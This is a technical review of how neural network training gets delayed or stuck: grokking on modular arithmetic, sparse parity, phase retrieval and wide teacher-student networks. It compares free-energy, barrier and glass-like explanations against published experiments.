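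Their measurements are better evidence. They trained networks of this size with 100 random seeds and estimated the LLC from the training data alone. After the networks had fitted the training pairs, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on the other pairs improved. The pattern also appeared with other primes, widths and training settings. However, changing the sampler's settings changed the estimates by orders of magnitude, so although the curves suggest which solution is simpler, they can't be converted into posterior odds.

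Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, measured volume more directly. They trained a one-layer transformer on half the pairs, with p = 67. Their sampler kept a running record of the combinations of training loss and test accuracy it had visited, and steered away from those it had visited often. Once the record settled, it gave the logarithm of the weight-space volume for each combination, up to a constant.

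At low training loss, the largest volume of weight space was at high test accuracy. If the prior is flat over the allowed range of weights, the difference in log volume at equal training loss is also the difference in log posterior mass. So for this network and prior, the posterior favours general solutions. The same was true for x² + y modulo 67, but for x³ + xy² + y the largest volume was at low test accuracy, so a network that memorised that task was not missing a preferred solution. Ordinary training did not generalise on that task either.

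### Does the drop in free energy predict the delay?

Cullen and colleagues do not use the LLC to predict timing, but Lakkapragada tried to do so with free energy. The hypothesis was

delay ∝ exp(β ΔF)

where ΔF is the change in free energy between the memorising and general solutions and β is an effective inverse temperature. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks with p = 53 on 40% of the pairs, and 168 of them grokked. A plot of the logarithm of the delay against ΔF for those 168 had a downward slope with a low R².

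The paper calls this consistent with the hypothesis, but the formula predicts an upward slope if β is positive. A downward slope would make sense if the left-hand side were a rate instead of a delay. The paper also defines ΔF as the earlier free energy minus the later one, which is positive when free energy falls, but then states that ΔF is negative, so it is unclear whether larger drops in free energy went with shorter or longer delays.

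A more basic flaw in the hypothesis is that the delay depends on the barrier, so the drop in free energy can predict the delay only if it correlates with the barrier. Chemists do find such correlations within families of similar reactions, where reactions that release more energy often have lower barriers (the Bell–Evans–Polanyi principle), but nobody has shown that this holds for grokking. If the 168 networks moved between the same two phases, the true ΔF should also have been nearly the same for all of them, and much of the spread in the plot may be estimation error. Leaving out the other 332 runs also removed any delay longer than the run.

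In Lakkapragada's inconclusive repeat on superposition networks, the slope was upward, but it turned downward with a simpler method of detecting the transitions.

### What causes the delay?

In a first-order transition, the favoured state switches from one distinct state to another, as it does between water and vapour. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) derives such a transition for networks trained with noise added directly to the weights until they reach equilibrium, so that the final distribution over weights is a Bayesian posterior.

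In calculations for modular addition with p = 401, almost no hidden unit responds to the regular wave patterns around the circle of numbers when noise is high. When the noise variance falls to about 0.227, a second state in which units respond strongly becomes competitive, and at about 0.175 it becomes dominant. Between these values, both kinds of unit coexist, like droplets in vapour. Intermediate responses are improbable, which creates a barrier between the two states that grows with p.

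Rubin and colleagues tested their theory by training 200 networks to learn a cubic polynomial, and the results agreed well. For modular addition they only solved the equations, and to make these tractable they added a sixth-power penalty on the strength of each pattern. The training set in this version of the problem also contains every pair, so, unlike in grokking, there are no unseen pairs for the network to fail on.

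The transition that Rubin and colleagues describe happens as the noise, sample size or width changes, not as training proceeds. If a network started without the pattern at a noise level where the posterior favours learning it, a barrier like this could delay the learning. They did not calculate how long the delay would be.

**Glass-like relaxation.** Zhang and colleagues reject a first-order transition because they found no barrier between memorising and generalising. The training loss did not have to rise along the way, and the available volume of parameter space did not shrink. The test accuracy that occupied the most volume at each training loss also changed continuously with the loss.

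They compare grokking to glass. A liquid that cools too fast solidifies in a disordered state, then slowly relaxes towards a more stable one. In their account, the optimiser lowers the training loss so quickly that the network ends up in a memorising state, where the gradients are too small to move it far.

Two further experiments fit this account. With the overall size of the weights held fixed, most of the delay disappeared and training stayed close to the states with the largest volume. An optimiser built from the sampler generalised with almost no memorising stage while the weights grew, but it took about 2,000 steps, no faster than the standard optimiser used for comparison.

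The volume map does not rule out a barrier, because it reduces each network to two numbers. There could be many half-right networks near the general solution, none of them connected to the memorising network at low loss. The map would then show plenty of volume at every test accuracy, even though a training run would have to pass through higher loss to reach the general solution. Rubin and colleagues also studied a different network, data set and measure of progress, so their result and this one can both be correct.

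**Diffusion along a valley.** Kozyrev proposes that memorisation brings the network to a connected set of weights with zero training loss, where the loss has no slope. Noise then moves the network at random until it reaches a wide region that contains the general solution. Descent covers a distance proportional to the number of steps, while a random walk covers a distance proportional to the square root of that number. If both stages cover the same distance and descent takes 1,000 steps, the random walk should take about a million, as in the first experiments.

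The match depends on assuming that the random steps are as long as the downhill ones. If they were a tenth as long, the walk would take 100 million steps. Kozyrev's model also adds noise of constant strength to the weights, whereas mini-batch noise with squared error would vanish in such a valley. Kozyrev reports no new experiments.

Kozyrev also suggests that the way out of the starting region may be narrow, which would create an entropic barrier. More training data would shrink the starting region and make the exit easier to find. This mechanism differs from free diffusion, but it would also explain why the delay shortens steeply as the training set grows.

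**Slow descent.** The network may instead drift slowly under weight decay, without needing noise, as many networks with large initial weights do.

| Explanation | Effect of halving the noise on the delay | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy barrier, as in a first-order transition | Squares the exponential factor | The same delay without noise |
| Free diffusion | Doubles it | The same delay without noise, or nearly straight paths |
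| Glass-like relaxation | No formula yet | The same delay when training lowers the loss slowly |
| Slow descent | Little change | Very different delays for copies of one network |

### Grokking without noise

Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, followed the weights of a transformer as it learned x² + y modulo 67. They added a small amount of noise to the weights as a probe, after checking that it did not change the course of training. The networks grokked even without mini-batch noise, since each step used all the training examples.

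In this setting, then, neither diffusion nor noise-driven escape can be the main cause of the delay. (An adaptive optimiser like the one they used can sometimes become unstable and jump without any noise, so this doesn't prove that the loss fell smoothly throughout.)

The distance the weights moved in 20 epochs fell from about 1 at the start to about 0.01 once the network had memorised the data, and to about 0.0001 by the end. Their path during the delay was nearly straight, with a fractal dimension of about 1. This measure compares the length of a path with the distance it covers, and is 2 for a random walk. Chan and colleagues also copied a network at different times and trained the copies with separate noise. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed close together for much longer than copies made at the start.

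They interpret all this as the arrested motion of a glass, and support the comparison by showing that randomly swapping weights shortens the delay. The slowing and the dependence on age do resemble a glass. But descent along a narrow channel with a shrinking gradient would look much the same, and it explains the straight path more simply, since molecules in a glass mostly rattle in place.

The way the delay depends on training settings is also evidence against a high energy barrier. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, summarise a fit by Kataria to 384 configurations of small networks. In that fit, which explains about 73% of the variation, doubling the learning rate shortens the delay by a factor of about 1.4, and doubling the weight decay shortens it by a factor of about 1.6. Escape over a high barrier would depend much more steeply on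 the learning rate. Simple drift under weight decay would halve the delay in both cases, which does not match the fit exactly either.

### The finite-size test

Physicists distinguish a phase transition from a smooth crossover by checking whether the change sharpens without limit as the system grows, so a sharp rise in one network's accuracy doesn't establish a phase transition.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this test in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, using the prime p as the system size. They trained transformers on different fractions of the pairs, with 50 seeds for each setting. They measured how strongly the network's internal activity on unseen pairs was concentrated in five directions, rather than measuring accuracy.

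In a first sweep of 13 primes up to 251, the change became sharper as p grew. When a statistic computed across seeds was plotted against training fraction, the curves for different primes crossed near 0.39. A denser sweep of six primes up to 397 put the crossing near 0.42. The peak variation between seeds kept growing with p. AIC favours continued growth over levelling off by about 4,400 to one (a difference of 16.8), although Bi and colleagues tried only one formula for levelling off.

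The evidence does not establish whether the transition was first-order. At the two largest primes, the statistic became negative, which can happen when two phases coexist but can also result from a few outlying seeds. Coexistence should produce two clusters of seeds, but the seeds formed only one.

Bi and colleagues argue that the shared crossing fits a transition better than a general slowdown. However, their measurements come from the end of training, which was limited to 40,000 steps. If less data slows grokking, some networks below the boundary may just have needed more steps to grok.

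Opus and Lu's results show how much a time limit can matter. They trained networks with p = 113 for up to 40,000 epochs, with 16 seeds at each training fraction. None grokked with 25% of the pairs, 11 did with 30%, and all 16 did with 40%. (Each fraction also used a different split of the data, so the fraction may not explain the whole difference.) At 30%, no run finished grokking before epoch 31,063, so a limit of 30,000 epochs would have changed the result from 11 out of 16 to none, with the same data and the same posterior.

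Their main experiment, which compared the weights of separately trained networks, failed because the code that aligned the networks changed the functions they computed. The grokking counts do not depend on that code.

### Trapped or still descending?

An energy barrier would make memorisation a metastable phase, like the unlearned state in deep linear networks with weight decay. A narrow exit from Kozyrev's valley would be an entropic barrier. A network held back by either barrier would be kinetically trapped if the posterior favours the general solution.

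Drift under weight decay is only a long descent, because the network makes progress throughout the delay. Free diffusion along a valley of constant width involves neither a descent nor a barrier, and its delay grows only in inverse proportion to the noise strength.

Glass-like relaxation could belong in either group. Many small barriers slow the molecules in a real glass, which would count as trapping. But Zhang and colleagues say that the memorising state is not metastable and attribute the delay to small gradients. On that explanation, grokking is a long descent rather than a case of trapping.

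One way to distinguish a gradual descent from a wait behind a single barrier is to copy a network halfway through the delay and train the copies with different noise. If the network is descending, the copies should generalise at about the same time, and sooner than a network that has only just memorised the data. If a single barrier is holding it back, the copies' remaining delays should vary widely and be no shorter on average than at the start of the delay. The copies that Chan and colleagues made stayed close together, as expected of a descent. But the experiment used so little noise that it provides little evidence about ordinary mini-batch training.

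Opus and Lu trained 16 networks on 40% of the pairs, and the training times are weak evidence against a single barrier. The networks reached lasting high accuracy after about 10,500 epochs on average, and the fastest took about 3,400. If the delays were purely exponential with that average, the chance of the fastest of 16 taking that long would be less than 1%. A fixed period of descent followed by an exponential wait would still fit.

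## Sparse parity and phase retrieval: enough data, too little computation

In modular addition, networks fit their training pairs long before they generalise. On some other problems, a network does no better than guessing for most of its training, although the training examples already determine the answer. Such problems have two thresholds for the amount of data. Above the information threshold, a computer with unlimited time could find a good solution. Above the higher algorithmic threshold, a known efficient algorithm can find one too. The range between them is the statistical-computational gap, which can shrink when someone invents a better algorithm.

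*Algorithmic Phase Transition for Large Independent Sets in Dense Hypergraphs* (2026) notes that classical complexity theory is often of little help in understanding these gaps because the data are random. Much of the evidence therefore comes from working out what particular classes of algorithm can do.

### Fifty bits, of which three matter

In sparse parity, each example is a string of n random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner has to find those k bits. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 candidate sets. A wrong set predicts each label correctly half the time, so every new example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 15 examples, fewer than one wrong set remains on average, and after 25 the chance that any remains is about 1 in 1,700. In general, roughly k log₂ n examples are enough, or about 17 in this case.

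Finding the set is harder, because a partly correct guess predicts the label no better than a guess with no correct bits. Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and the guess is x₁x₂x₄. Their product is x₃x₄, which is +1 half the time, so the guess is right on half the examples. A learner therefore cannot improve a guess one bit at a time. A computer can easily test all 19,600 sets. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, about 100 examples still determine the answer, but there are about 3 × 10²³ sets to test.

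A statistical-query algorithm learns from averages over the data, given with limited accuracy, rather than from individual examples. SGD is similar, since a gradient is an average over a batch. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) cites a theorem that such algorithms need on the order of nᵏ queries to learn a sparse parity of k out of n bits. For n = 50 and k = 3, nᵏ is 125,000.

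The theorem doesn't cover every algorithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when the labels have no errors, each example is a linear equation modulo 2. Gaussian elimination quickly solves slightly more than n such equations, whatever the value of k.

Plain elimination fails when some labels are wrong, because it needs a set of examples with no errors. If 10% of labels are wrong, a set of 50 examples is free of errors about once in 200 tries, but a set of 1,000 only about once in 10⁴⁶. Barak and colleagues report the common belief that, with even a little noise, the number of steps needed to solve sparse parity grows like n to a power proportional to k.

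The count of 17 examples assumes a prior spread evenly over the 19,600 sets, but a network has a prior over weights. According to Barak and colleagues, the probability that a randomly initialised network resembles a sparse parity is exponentially small in n. Each example halves the posterior mass of functions that fit only by luck, so a rough count suggests that the network's posterior favours the parity only after a number of examples proportional to n, which is more than k log n but far fewer than nᵏ.

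### How SGD finds the bits

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on parities with n up to 30 and k up to 4, using fresh examples at every step. For every combination of settings they tried, at least one learning rate led to a solution within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The number of steps needed grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, though it grew more steeply on larger problems. In most networks, including those trained with n = 50 and k = 3, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped sharply.

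The evidence suggests that this is a gradual descent, although it looks like random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Runs with the same initial weights but different batches also finished at similar times, as expected if training progresses gradually rather than waiting to cross a barrier.

The gradient contains a faint signal from the start. An example is a single ReLU unit whose weights all equal 1, with k = 4 and n = 51. Under a simple loss that rewards agreement with the label, the gradient on weight i equals, up to sign, the average of the label times xᵢ, where examples count as zero unless most of their bits are +1. The label times xᵢ is a product of three bits if bit i is relevant and five if it is not. Products of three bits are slightly more correlated with the majority, so the average has a size of about 0.0011 for a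 relevant bit and 0.00007 for an irrelevant one.

Single examples vary by about 0.7 around these averages, so it takes more than 400,000 examples just to reduce the noise to the size of the difference. Exhaustive search would need about 30 examples to identify the set.

Barak and colleagues also analysed a network whose plateau is easy to calculate. It splits the inputs into k groups, each containing one relevant bit, and multiplies together one weighted sum per group. With k = 3 and all weights starting at 1, each relevant weight w grows at the rate w², so w = 1/(1 − t). If each group has 10,000 bits, w has to reach about 100 before the relevant bit stands out from the combined effect of the others. This happens at t = 0.99, and w grows without limit as t approaches 1, so the network spends 99% of the time near chance. The calculation has no noise and no barrier, so a run that stops on the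 plateau was too short rather than kinetically trapped.

In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) proved that a version of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient component needs about nᵏ⁻¹ fresh examples, down from nᵏ⁺¹ in an earlier guarantee by Barak and colleagues. For n = 50 and k = 3, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 2,500 examples instead of 6.25 million. Each example supplies n gradient components per hidden unit, so the total per unit is about nᵏ, which matches the query bound. However, their network raises each unit's input to the power k, so the designer has to know k in advance.

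More computation can also make up for less data. Kou and colleagues describe a result by Suzuki and colleagues in which noisy gradient descent needs only about n examples, but the network's width and number of steps are exponential in n. Barak and colleagues found that ordinary SGD with weight decay can learn from a fixed set of far fewer than nᵏ examples if it reuses them. The network memorises the examples first and generalises later, as in modular addition.

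### Phase retrieval and the uninformative start

In phase retrieval, the unknown is a vector of d numbers. Each measurement takes the inner product of this vector with a known random vector and discards the sign. The unknown vector and its negative produce the same measurements, so an algorithm can recover the vector only up to an overall sign.

With exactly d noiseless measurements, every choice of signs gives a vector that fits. One more measurement rules out all but the true vector and its negative. The information threshold for exact recovery is therefore about one measurement per unknown, but with d = 100, trying every choice of signs would mean solving about 10³⁰ systems of equations.

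Approximate message passing (AMP) is an efficient alternative. It repeatedly updates its estimate of every unknown, with a correction that removes the effect of each estimate on itself. In large problems, a short recursion called state evolution predicts its accuracy. For noiseless phase retrieval, the recursion predicts that AMP does better than chance above 0.5 measurements per unknown and recovers the vector exactly above about 1.13. Between 1 and 1.13, the measurements determine the vector, but AMP does not recover it exactly.

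Gradient descent has trouble at the start because a random vector in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to the true one, with an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. How much information the gradient gives about the true direction there depends on the target's information exponent ℓ. If z is the input's component along the true direction, the target can be written as a sum of the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, and ℓ is the order of the first one that appears in the sum.

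The useful part of the gradient is proportional to the overlap raised to the power ℓ − 1. At an overlap of 0.01, it is a hundred times weaker for ℓ = 3 than for ℓ = 2. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, cite a result by Ben Arous and colleagues that SGD with one fresh example per step needs on the order of d^(ℓ−1) steps to do better than chance. For d = 10,000, that is about 10,000 steps when ℓ = 2 and 100 million when ℓ = 3. In phase retrieval ℓ = 2, so the overlap at first grows by a roughly constant percentage per step, and the initial delay is moderate.

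Reusing data can remove this delay for some targets. Dandi and colleagues ran simulations with d = 5,000, 15,000 examples and the target z³ − 3z. Gradient descent learned nothing with fresh batches, but found the direction in two steps when it reused the same batch. The first step adds a little of each example to the weights, in proportion to its label. When the example is reused, the network's response to it already depends on that label, so the second gradient contains powers of the label. The label z³ − 3z has zero correlation with z, but the average of its cube times z is 324.

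This does not work for phase retrieval. The label is the same for z and −z, so no function of the label correlates with z. Dandi and colleagues proved that gradient descent then learns nothing in any number of steps that does not grow with d, even if it reuses the data. They say a symmetry also causes this difficulty for specialisation in committee machines, a simple kind of two-layer network. The theorem does not rule out success in a number of steps that grows only like log d. It also holds for any fixed number of measurements per unknown, so it gives no threshold to compare with AMP's 1.13.

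*Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) gives the general rule that reusing data replaces the information exponent with the generative exponent, the lowest exponent that any transformation of the labels can give. This lowers the exponent from 4 to 2 for the fourth Hermite polynomial but doesn't change it for parity, because transforming a two-valued label can only shift and rescale it.

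### When a posterior sampler fails too

SGD's noise is not thermal, so its failures might be specific to SGD. *Marvels and pitfalls of the Langevin algorithm in noisy high-dimensional inference* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2018) studies Langevin dynamics, which has thermal noise and whose long-run distribution is exactly the posterior. The task is to recover a vector of N numbers from a noisy matrix, with an entry for every pair of numbers, and a noisy tensor, with an entry for every triple. Their noise variances are Δ₂ and Δ₃, respectively.

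Their free-energy formula describes a gap in terms of phases. At Δ₂ = 2 and Δ₃ = 0.2, an informative phase with an overlap of about 0.77 has a free energy 0.105 nats per unknown below that of the uninformative phase, with a barrier of about 0.0007 nats per unknown between them. For N = 100,000, the posterior favours the informative phase by about 10,500 nats, but the barrier is about 69 nats, which by the thermal law would multiply the waiting time by about 10³⁰. AMP also fails at these values.

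When Δ₂ is below 1, AMP succeeds whatever the value of Δ₃. While the overlap is small, each iteration multiplies it by about 1/Δ₂. At Δ₂ = 0.7, an overlap of 0.0001 takes about 26 iterations to become large.

Langevin dynamics can still fail in this region. Without a signal, it would approach glassy states, which are numerous, nearly flat and unrelated to the true vector. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues assume that it first does so with a signal too. A small overlap with the true vector then grows or shrinks by a factor of (1 − q)/Δ₂, where q is the similarity of two samples from one glassy state. The tensor's noise makes the landscape rough. This noise has more effect when Δ₃ is low, because the posterior then gives the tensor more weight.

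| Δ₂ | Δ₃ | q | Factor for AMP | Factor for Langevin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.43 | 0.80 |

Better tensor data therefore makes Langevin dynamics fail. By this argument, the dynamics succeed only when Δ₂ is below both 1 and √(Δ₃/2). At Δ₃ = 1, the formula limits Δ₂ to 0.71, and numerical solutions of the exact equations for large N suggest that the waiting time diverges near 0.72. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues did not prove the divergence, and they call the formula heuristic.

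This is a clear case of kinetic trapping, because the posterior favours the informative phase and the dynamics is a correct sampler for that posterior. The trapping also happens without thermal noise. *Thresholds of descending algorithms in inference problems* (2020) plots the limits for Langevin dynamics at three temperatures, including zero, where it becomes gradient descent, and all three lie inside the region where AMP succeeds. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues avoided the trap by fitting the matrix first and introducing the tensor gradually, although this means sampling from the wrong posterior for part of the run.

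### Theorems, conjectures and recent changes

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| About k log n examples determine a sparse parity | Theorem |
| Statistical-query algorithms need about nᵏ queries to learn it | Theorem, for that class only |
| Every algorithm needs a number of steps like n to a power proportional to k when labels are noisy | Conjecture |
| No efficient algorithm beats AMP on the matrix-tensor problem | Conjecture |
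| Langevin dynamics fails in part of the region where AMP succeeds | Numerical extrapolation and a heuristic argument |

In 2026, AI systems overturned several beliefs about what is computationally hard. In October, OpenAI said that its models had generated a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). This hypothesis is a widely used assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. The statistical-query bound does not depend on it, because the bound counts queries directly. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that month, and none has sparse parity or phase retrieval in its title.

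A closer warning comes from noisy k-XOR, a related problem in which each equation involves only k of the n unknown bits. A common method based on low-degree polynomials predicts that the problem is hard with fewer than about n^(k/2) equations, however rare the errors. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) shows that algorithms built on Gaussian elimination succeed with fewer equations when errors are rare enough. For k = 5, n = 1,000 and an error rate of 0.4%, the predicted threshold is about 32 million equations. Ignoring constants, algorithms from 2024 need about 250,000 and Bangachev's needs about 63,000.

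The new algorithm does not carry over directly to sparse parity, where each equation involves about half of the bits and the hidden set is small. But in both problems, elimination succeeds even though a lower bound for a restricted class of algorithms suggests that the problem is hard. Such a bound is better evidence about SGD, which works with averages, than about all algorithms.

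## Wide teacher-student networks: a preferred solution that training rarely finds

The hidden object is a set of bits in sparse parity, a vector in phase retrieval, and a whole neural network in a teacher-student problem. The teacher, a network with random weights, labels random inputs, and a student network of the same form trains on those labels. For wide networks, theorists have calculated which solution the posterior favours and the test error of the main competing solution, so they can compare a stalled training run with a prediction.

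Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, studied teachers that compute

y = (1/√k) Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢ · x/√d) + noise

Here x is a list of d random numbers and σ is the activation function. Each of the k hidden neurons has a weight vector wᵢ and a read-out weight vᵢ, and the noise has variance Δ. The width k grows in proportion to d, and the number of examples n in proportion to d², because there are kd hidden weights to learn. The theory describes large d at a fixed data ratio α = n/d².

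In the experiments, k was half of d. At d = 150 the student has 75 hidden neurons with 11,250 weights, so α = 1 means 22,500 examples, or two per weight. The student's prior and noise model match those that generated the teacher and its labels, so on average no method can predict new labels better than the student's posterior.

### Learning the function without matching the neurons

The activation is a sum of Hermite polynomials, so the teacher's function splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. At d = 150, the linear part has 150 coefficients, the quadratic part has 11,325, and the cubic part has about 574,000, far too many to determine separately from 22,500 examples. But all these coefficients come from the teacher's 11,250 weights, so a student whose neurons match the teacher's gets every part right, while the cubic and higher parts act like noise for a student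 without matching neurons.

In the universal solution, the student learns the linear part almost perfectly and the quadratic part as well as the data allow, but almost none of its neurons match a teacher neuron. This is possible because many sets of neurons produce the same quadratic part. For example, when all read-outs equal 1, rotated mixtures of the teacher's neurons leave the quadratic part unchanged. The overlap between a student neuron and a teacher neuron, defined as their dot product divided by d, is about 1 for a match but typically about 1/√d in the universal solution, or 0.08 at d = 150. Barbier and colleagues call this solution universal because its error is the same whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or ±1.

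In the specialised solution, a substantial share of the student's neurons each match a different teacher neuron. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, so with 75 neurons and equal read-outs there are 75! (about 10¹⁰⁹) equivalent versions of a full match.

The universal solution already predicts well. With ReLU and equal read-outs, the parts beyond the quadratic account for only about 3% of the variation in the labels.

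### Which solution the posterior favours

The theory describes each solution by a few averages, called order parameters. One measures how well the student's quadratic part agrees with the teacher's. The others measure the overlap between matched student and teacher neurons, and these overlaps are zero in the universal solution. Each read-out size has its own overlap, because neurons with larger read-outs affect the labels more and take less data to learn. The order parameters determine each solution's error and free energy. The free energies cross at a data ratio called α_sp, above which the posterior favours the specialised solution.

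For ReLU with Δ = 0.0001, Barbier and colleagues predict:

| Read-out weights | α_sp | Universal error at α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 0.22 | 0.01217 |
| Random ±1 | 0.12 | 0.01218 |
| Gaussian | 0.02 | 0.01210 |

These are squared errors of the posterior's average prediction, excluding label noise. At α = 5, the specialised solution's error is about 0.000011, roughly 1,100 times lower.

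The two errors also show how fast the posterior's preference grows. The probability of a data set is the product of the probabilities of its examples, each predicted from the ones before it. If the predictions are Gaussian, as the theory assumes, each new example adds

½ log[(Δ + universal error) / (Δ + specialised error)]

to the free-energy lead of the specialised solution. At α = 5 this is about 2.35 nats. At d = 150, adding 1,000 examples to the existing 112,500 would therefore multiply the posterior odds by more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

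Label noise weakens the preference. At Δ = 0.1, the noise is about nine times as large as the parts beyond the quadratic. An earlier version of the theory, in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), put the transition for equal read-outs at α = 5.54 for Δ = 0.1 and at about 0.5 for Δ = 0.0001. The later version lowered the estimate for Δ = 0.0001 to 0.22, but α = 5 is well above either value.

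The predictions come from the replica method, a technique from physics that often gives correct answers without a proof. Barbier and colleagues did not expect their formulas to be exact, and they report one case where they fail. With a purely quadratic activation and Gaussian weights, rotating the neurons changes neither the labels nor the prior, so the posterior does not favour a match. The formula wrongly predicts one, though its free energy is off by less than 1%. For other activations, the predicted errors agreed closely with posterior samples at d = 150. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to deeper networks, whose first layers need less data to specialise than later ones.

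### Starting a sampler near the teacher

The experimenters knew the teacher's weights, so they could study the specialised solution without searching for it. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a gradient-based posterior sampler like NUTS, from the teacher's weights and from random weights, and compared the results. The runs used d = 150 and Δ = 0.1, with 10 teachers and training sets for each setting.

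With ReLU and equal read-outs, runs that started at the teacher had the error predicted for the specialised solution, while runs from random weights stayed at the universal error. Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, also ended close to the universal solution. With tanh(2x) and equal read-outs, however, HMC reached the specialised solution from random weights too.

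A run that stays near the teacher shows only that the specialised solution is stable, not that the posterior favours it. In the earlier experiments by Barbier and colleagues, samplers that started near the teacher stayed in the specialised solution even at some data ratios below α_sp, where it was only metastable. The evidence that the posterior favours this solution above α_sp comes from the free-energy calculation.

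With ±1 weights, a simpler sampler, Metropolis–Hastings, found the specialised solution only when it started near the teacher. From random weights, it could get stuck in a disordered state worse than the universal solution. In that range, an efficient algorithm called GAMP-RIE still reached the universal error, but it can't specialise because it estimates only the linear and quadratic parts.

### How the wait grows with size

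Runs from random starts do sometimes reach the specialised solution when the noise is low and the network is small. Barbier and colleagues measured how the time this takes grows with d.

For Adam, they used ReLU, Δ = 0.0001 and α = 5, with the student's read-outs fixed at the teacher's values. They averaged the test loss over 10 updates and recorded when it first fell below a threshold of 0.008, 0.010 or 0.012, all below the universal error. For each d, they tried batch sizes up to a quarter of the data set and kept the one that needed the fewest updates, so a poor choice of batch size doesn't explain the wait. Students that crossed the threshold then approached the specialised error.

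For HMC, they set Δ = 0.1 and α = 1 and used a polynomial activation with a quadratic and a cubic term. They recorded when the agreement between the quadratic parts rose clearly above its universal value. The runs lasted 4,000 iterations for equal read-outs and 2,000 for the others.

They averaged each waiting time over 10 teachers and data sets, then fitted an exponential, exp(ad + b), and a power law, ad^b. Both formulas have two adjustable numbers, so the one with the lower χ² fits better. The table gives χ² for the three thresholds in each test.

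| Method and read-outs | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, all 1 | 5.57, 9.00, 21.1 | 32.3, 26.5, 61.1 |
| Adam, ±1 | 4.51, 6.84, 12.7 | 12.0, 17.4, 16.0 |
| Adam, uniform | 5.08, 1.44, 4.21 | 8.26, 8.57, 3.82 |
| Adam, Gaussian | 2.66, 0.76, 3.02 | 0.55, 2.31, 1.36 |
| HMC, all 1 | 2.22, 1.47, 1.14 | 8.01, 7.25, 6.35 |
| HMC, ±1 | 1.88, 2.12, 1.70 | 8.10, 7.70, 8.57 |
| HMC, Gaussian | 0.66, 0.44, 0.26 | 0.62, 0.53, 0.39 |

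The exponential fits better at every threshold when the read-outs are all 1 or ±1. For Gaussian read-outs, the results don't favour either formula. Gaussian read-outs make a few neurons much more influential than the rest, and a student may be able to learn those first.

The published error bars are standard deviations across the 10 teachers. If the fits used them instead of the smaller standard error of the mean, the χ² values are about ten times too small. Correcting this would widen the gap between the formulas, but it would also mean the exponential often fits poorly.

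### Why this plateau is strong evidence of trapping

Adam and HMC both slowed down near the universal solution predicted by the theory. A single network drawn from the posterior has twice the error of the posterior's average prediction, because on average it lies as far from that prediction as the teacher does. For the ReLU networks, this gives a single-network error of about 0.024. Adam's test loss levelled off near this value both when the read-outs were all 1 and when they were ±1, and the plateau lasted longer in larger networks. The HMC runs slowed down near the predicted agreement of 0.883 for equal read-outs and 0.868 for ±1. They later settled within about 1% of the 0.941 and 0.948 predicted for the specialised solution.

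A plateau by itself shows only that progress has slowed, and the network might already be in the best solution the data support. Here the theory predicts an alternative solution, with its error and free energy, independently of the training runs. The height of the plateau identifies the phase the network is in, and the free energies show that the posterior favours a different one.

It is less clear how the network eventually escapes. Barbier and colleagues describe the waiting time as growing like exp(cd), where c is less than 1 and depends on the activation. The free energies grow like d², as does the number of weights, so the exponent would probably grow like d² if the whole hidden layer had to match the teacher at once. An exponent proportional to d, the number of weights in one neuron, would make sense if a few neurons match first and make it easier for the rest, as a crystal grows from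 a nucleus. The fits don't test this explanation.

### With fresh examples, the wait grows as a power of the width

In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) analysed SGD on the same kind of problem, but with a new, noiseless example at every step. All read-outs were fixed at 1. With learning rate η, the student learns the linear part in about d/η steps and the quadratic part in about d²/η. The loss then stays level until student neurons begin to match teacher neurons. For ReLU, their formula gives a plateau loss of 0.0225. The fixed-data plateau is slightly higher because 5d² noisy examples don't determine the quadratic part perfectly.

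The length of the plateau depends on r, the lowest degree above two among the Hermite polynomials that make up the activation. It is 4 for ReLU and 3 for tanh. During the plateau, the overlap ω between a student neuron and a teacher neuron grows at a rate proportional to

η ω^(r−1) / (kd)

Here r has the same role as the information exponent does for a single hidden direction, and most of the wait again comes at the beginning, while the overlap is small. Being able to match any of k teacher neurons shortens the wait slightly, because each student neuron's largest starting overlap is about √(2 log k) times the typical one, or nearly three times for k = 75.

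Adding up the growth gives a waiting time of order k^(1+r/2) at a fixed learning rate, ignoring logarithmic factors. In very wide networks, SGD noise eventually forces the learning rate down, and the waiting time becomes order k^r.

| Activation | r | Examples at a fixed learning rate | Examples when noise limits the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 3 | k^2.5 | k³ |
| ReLU | 4 | k³ | k⁴ |

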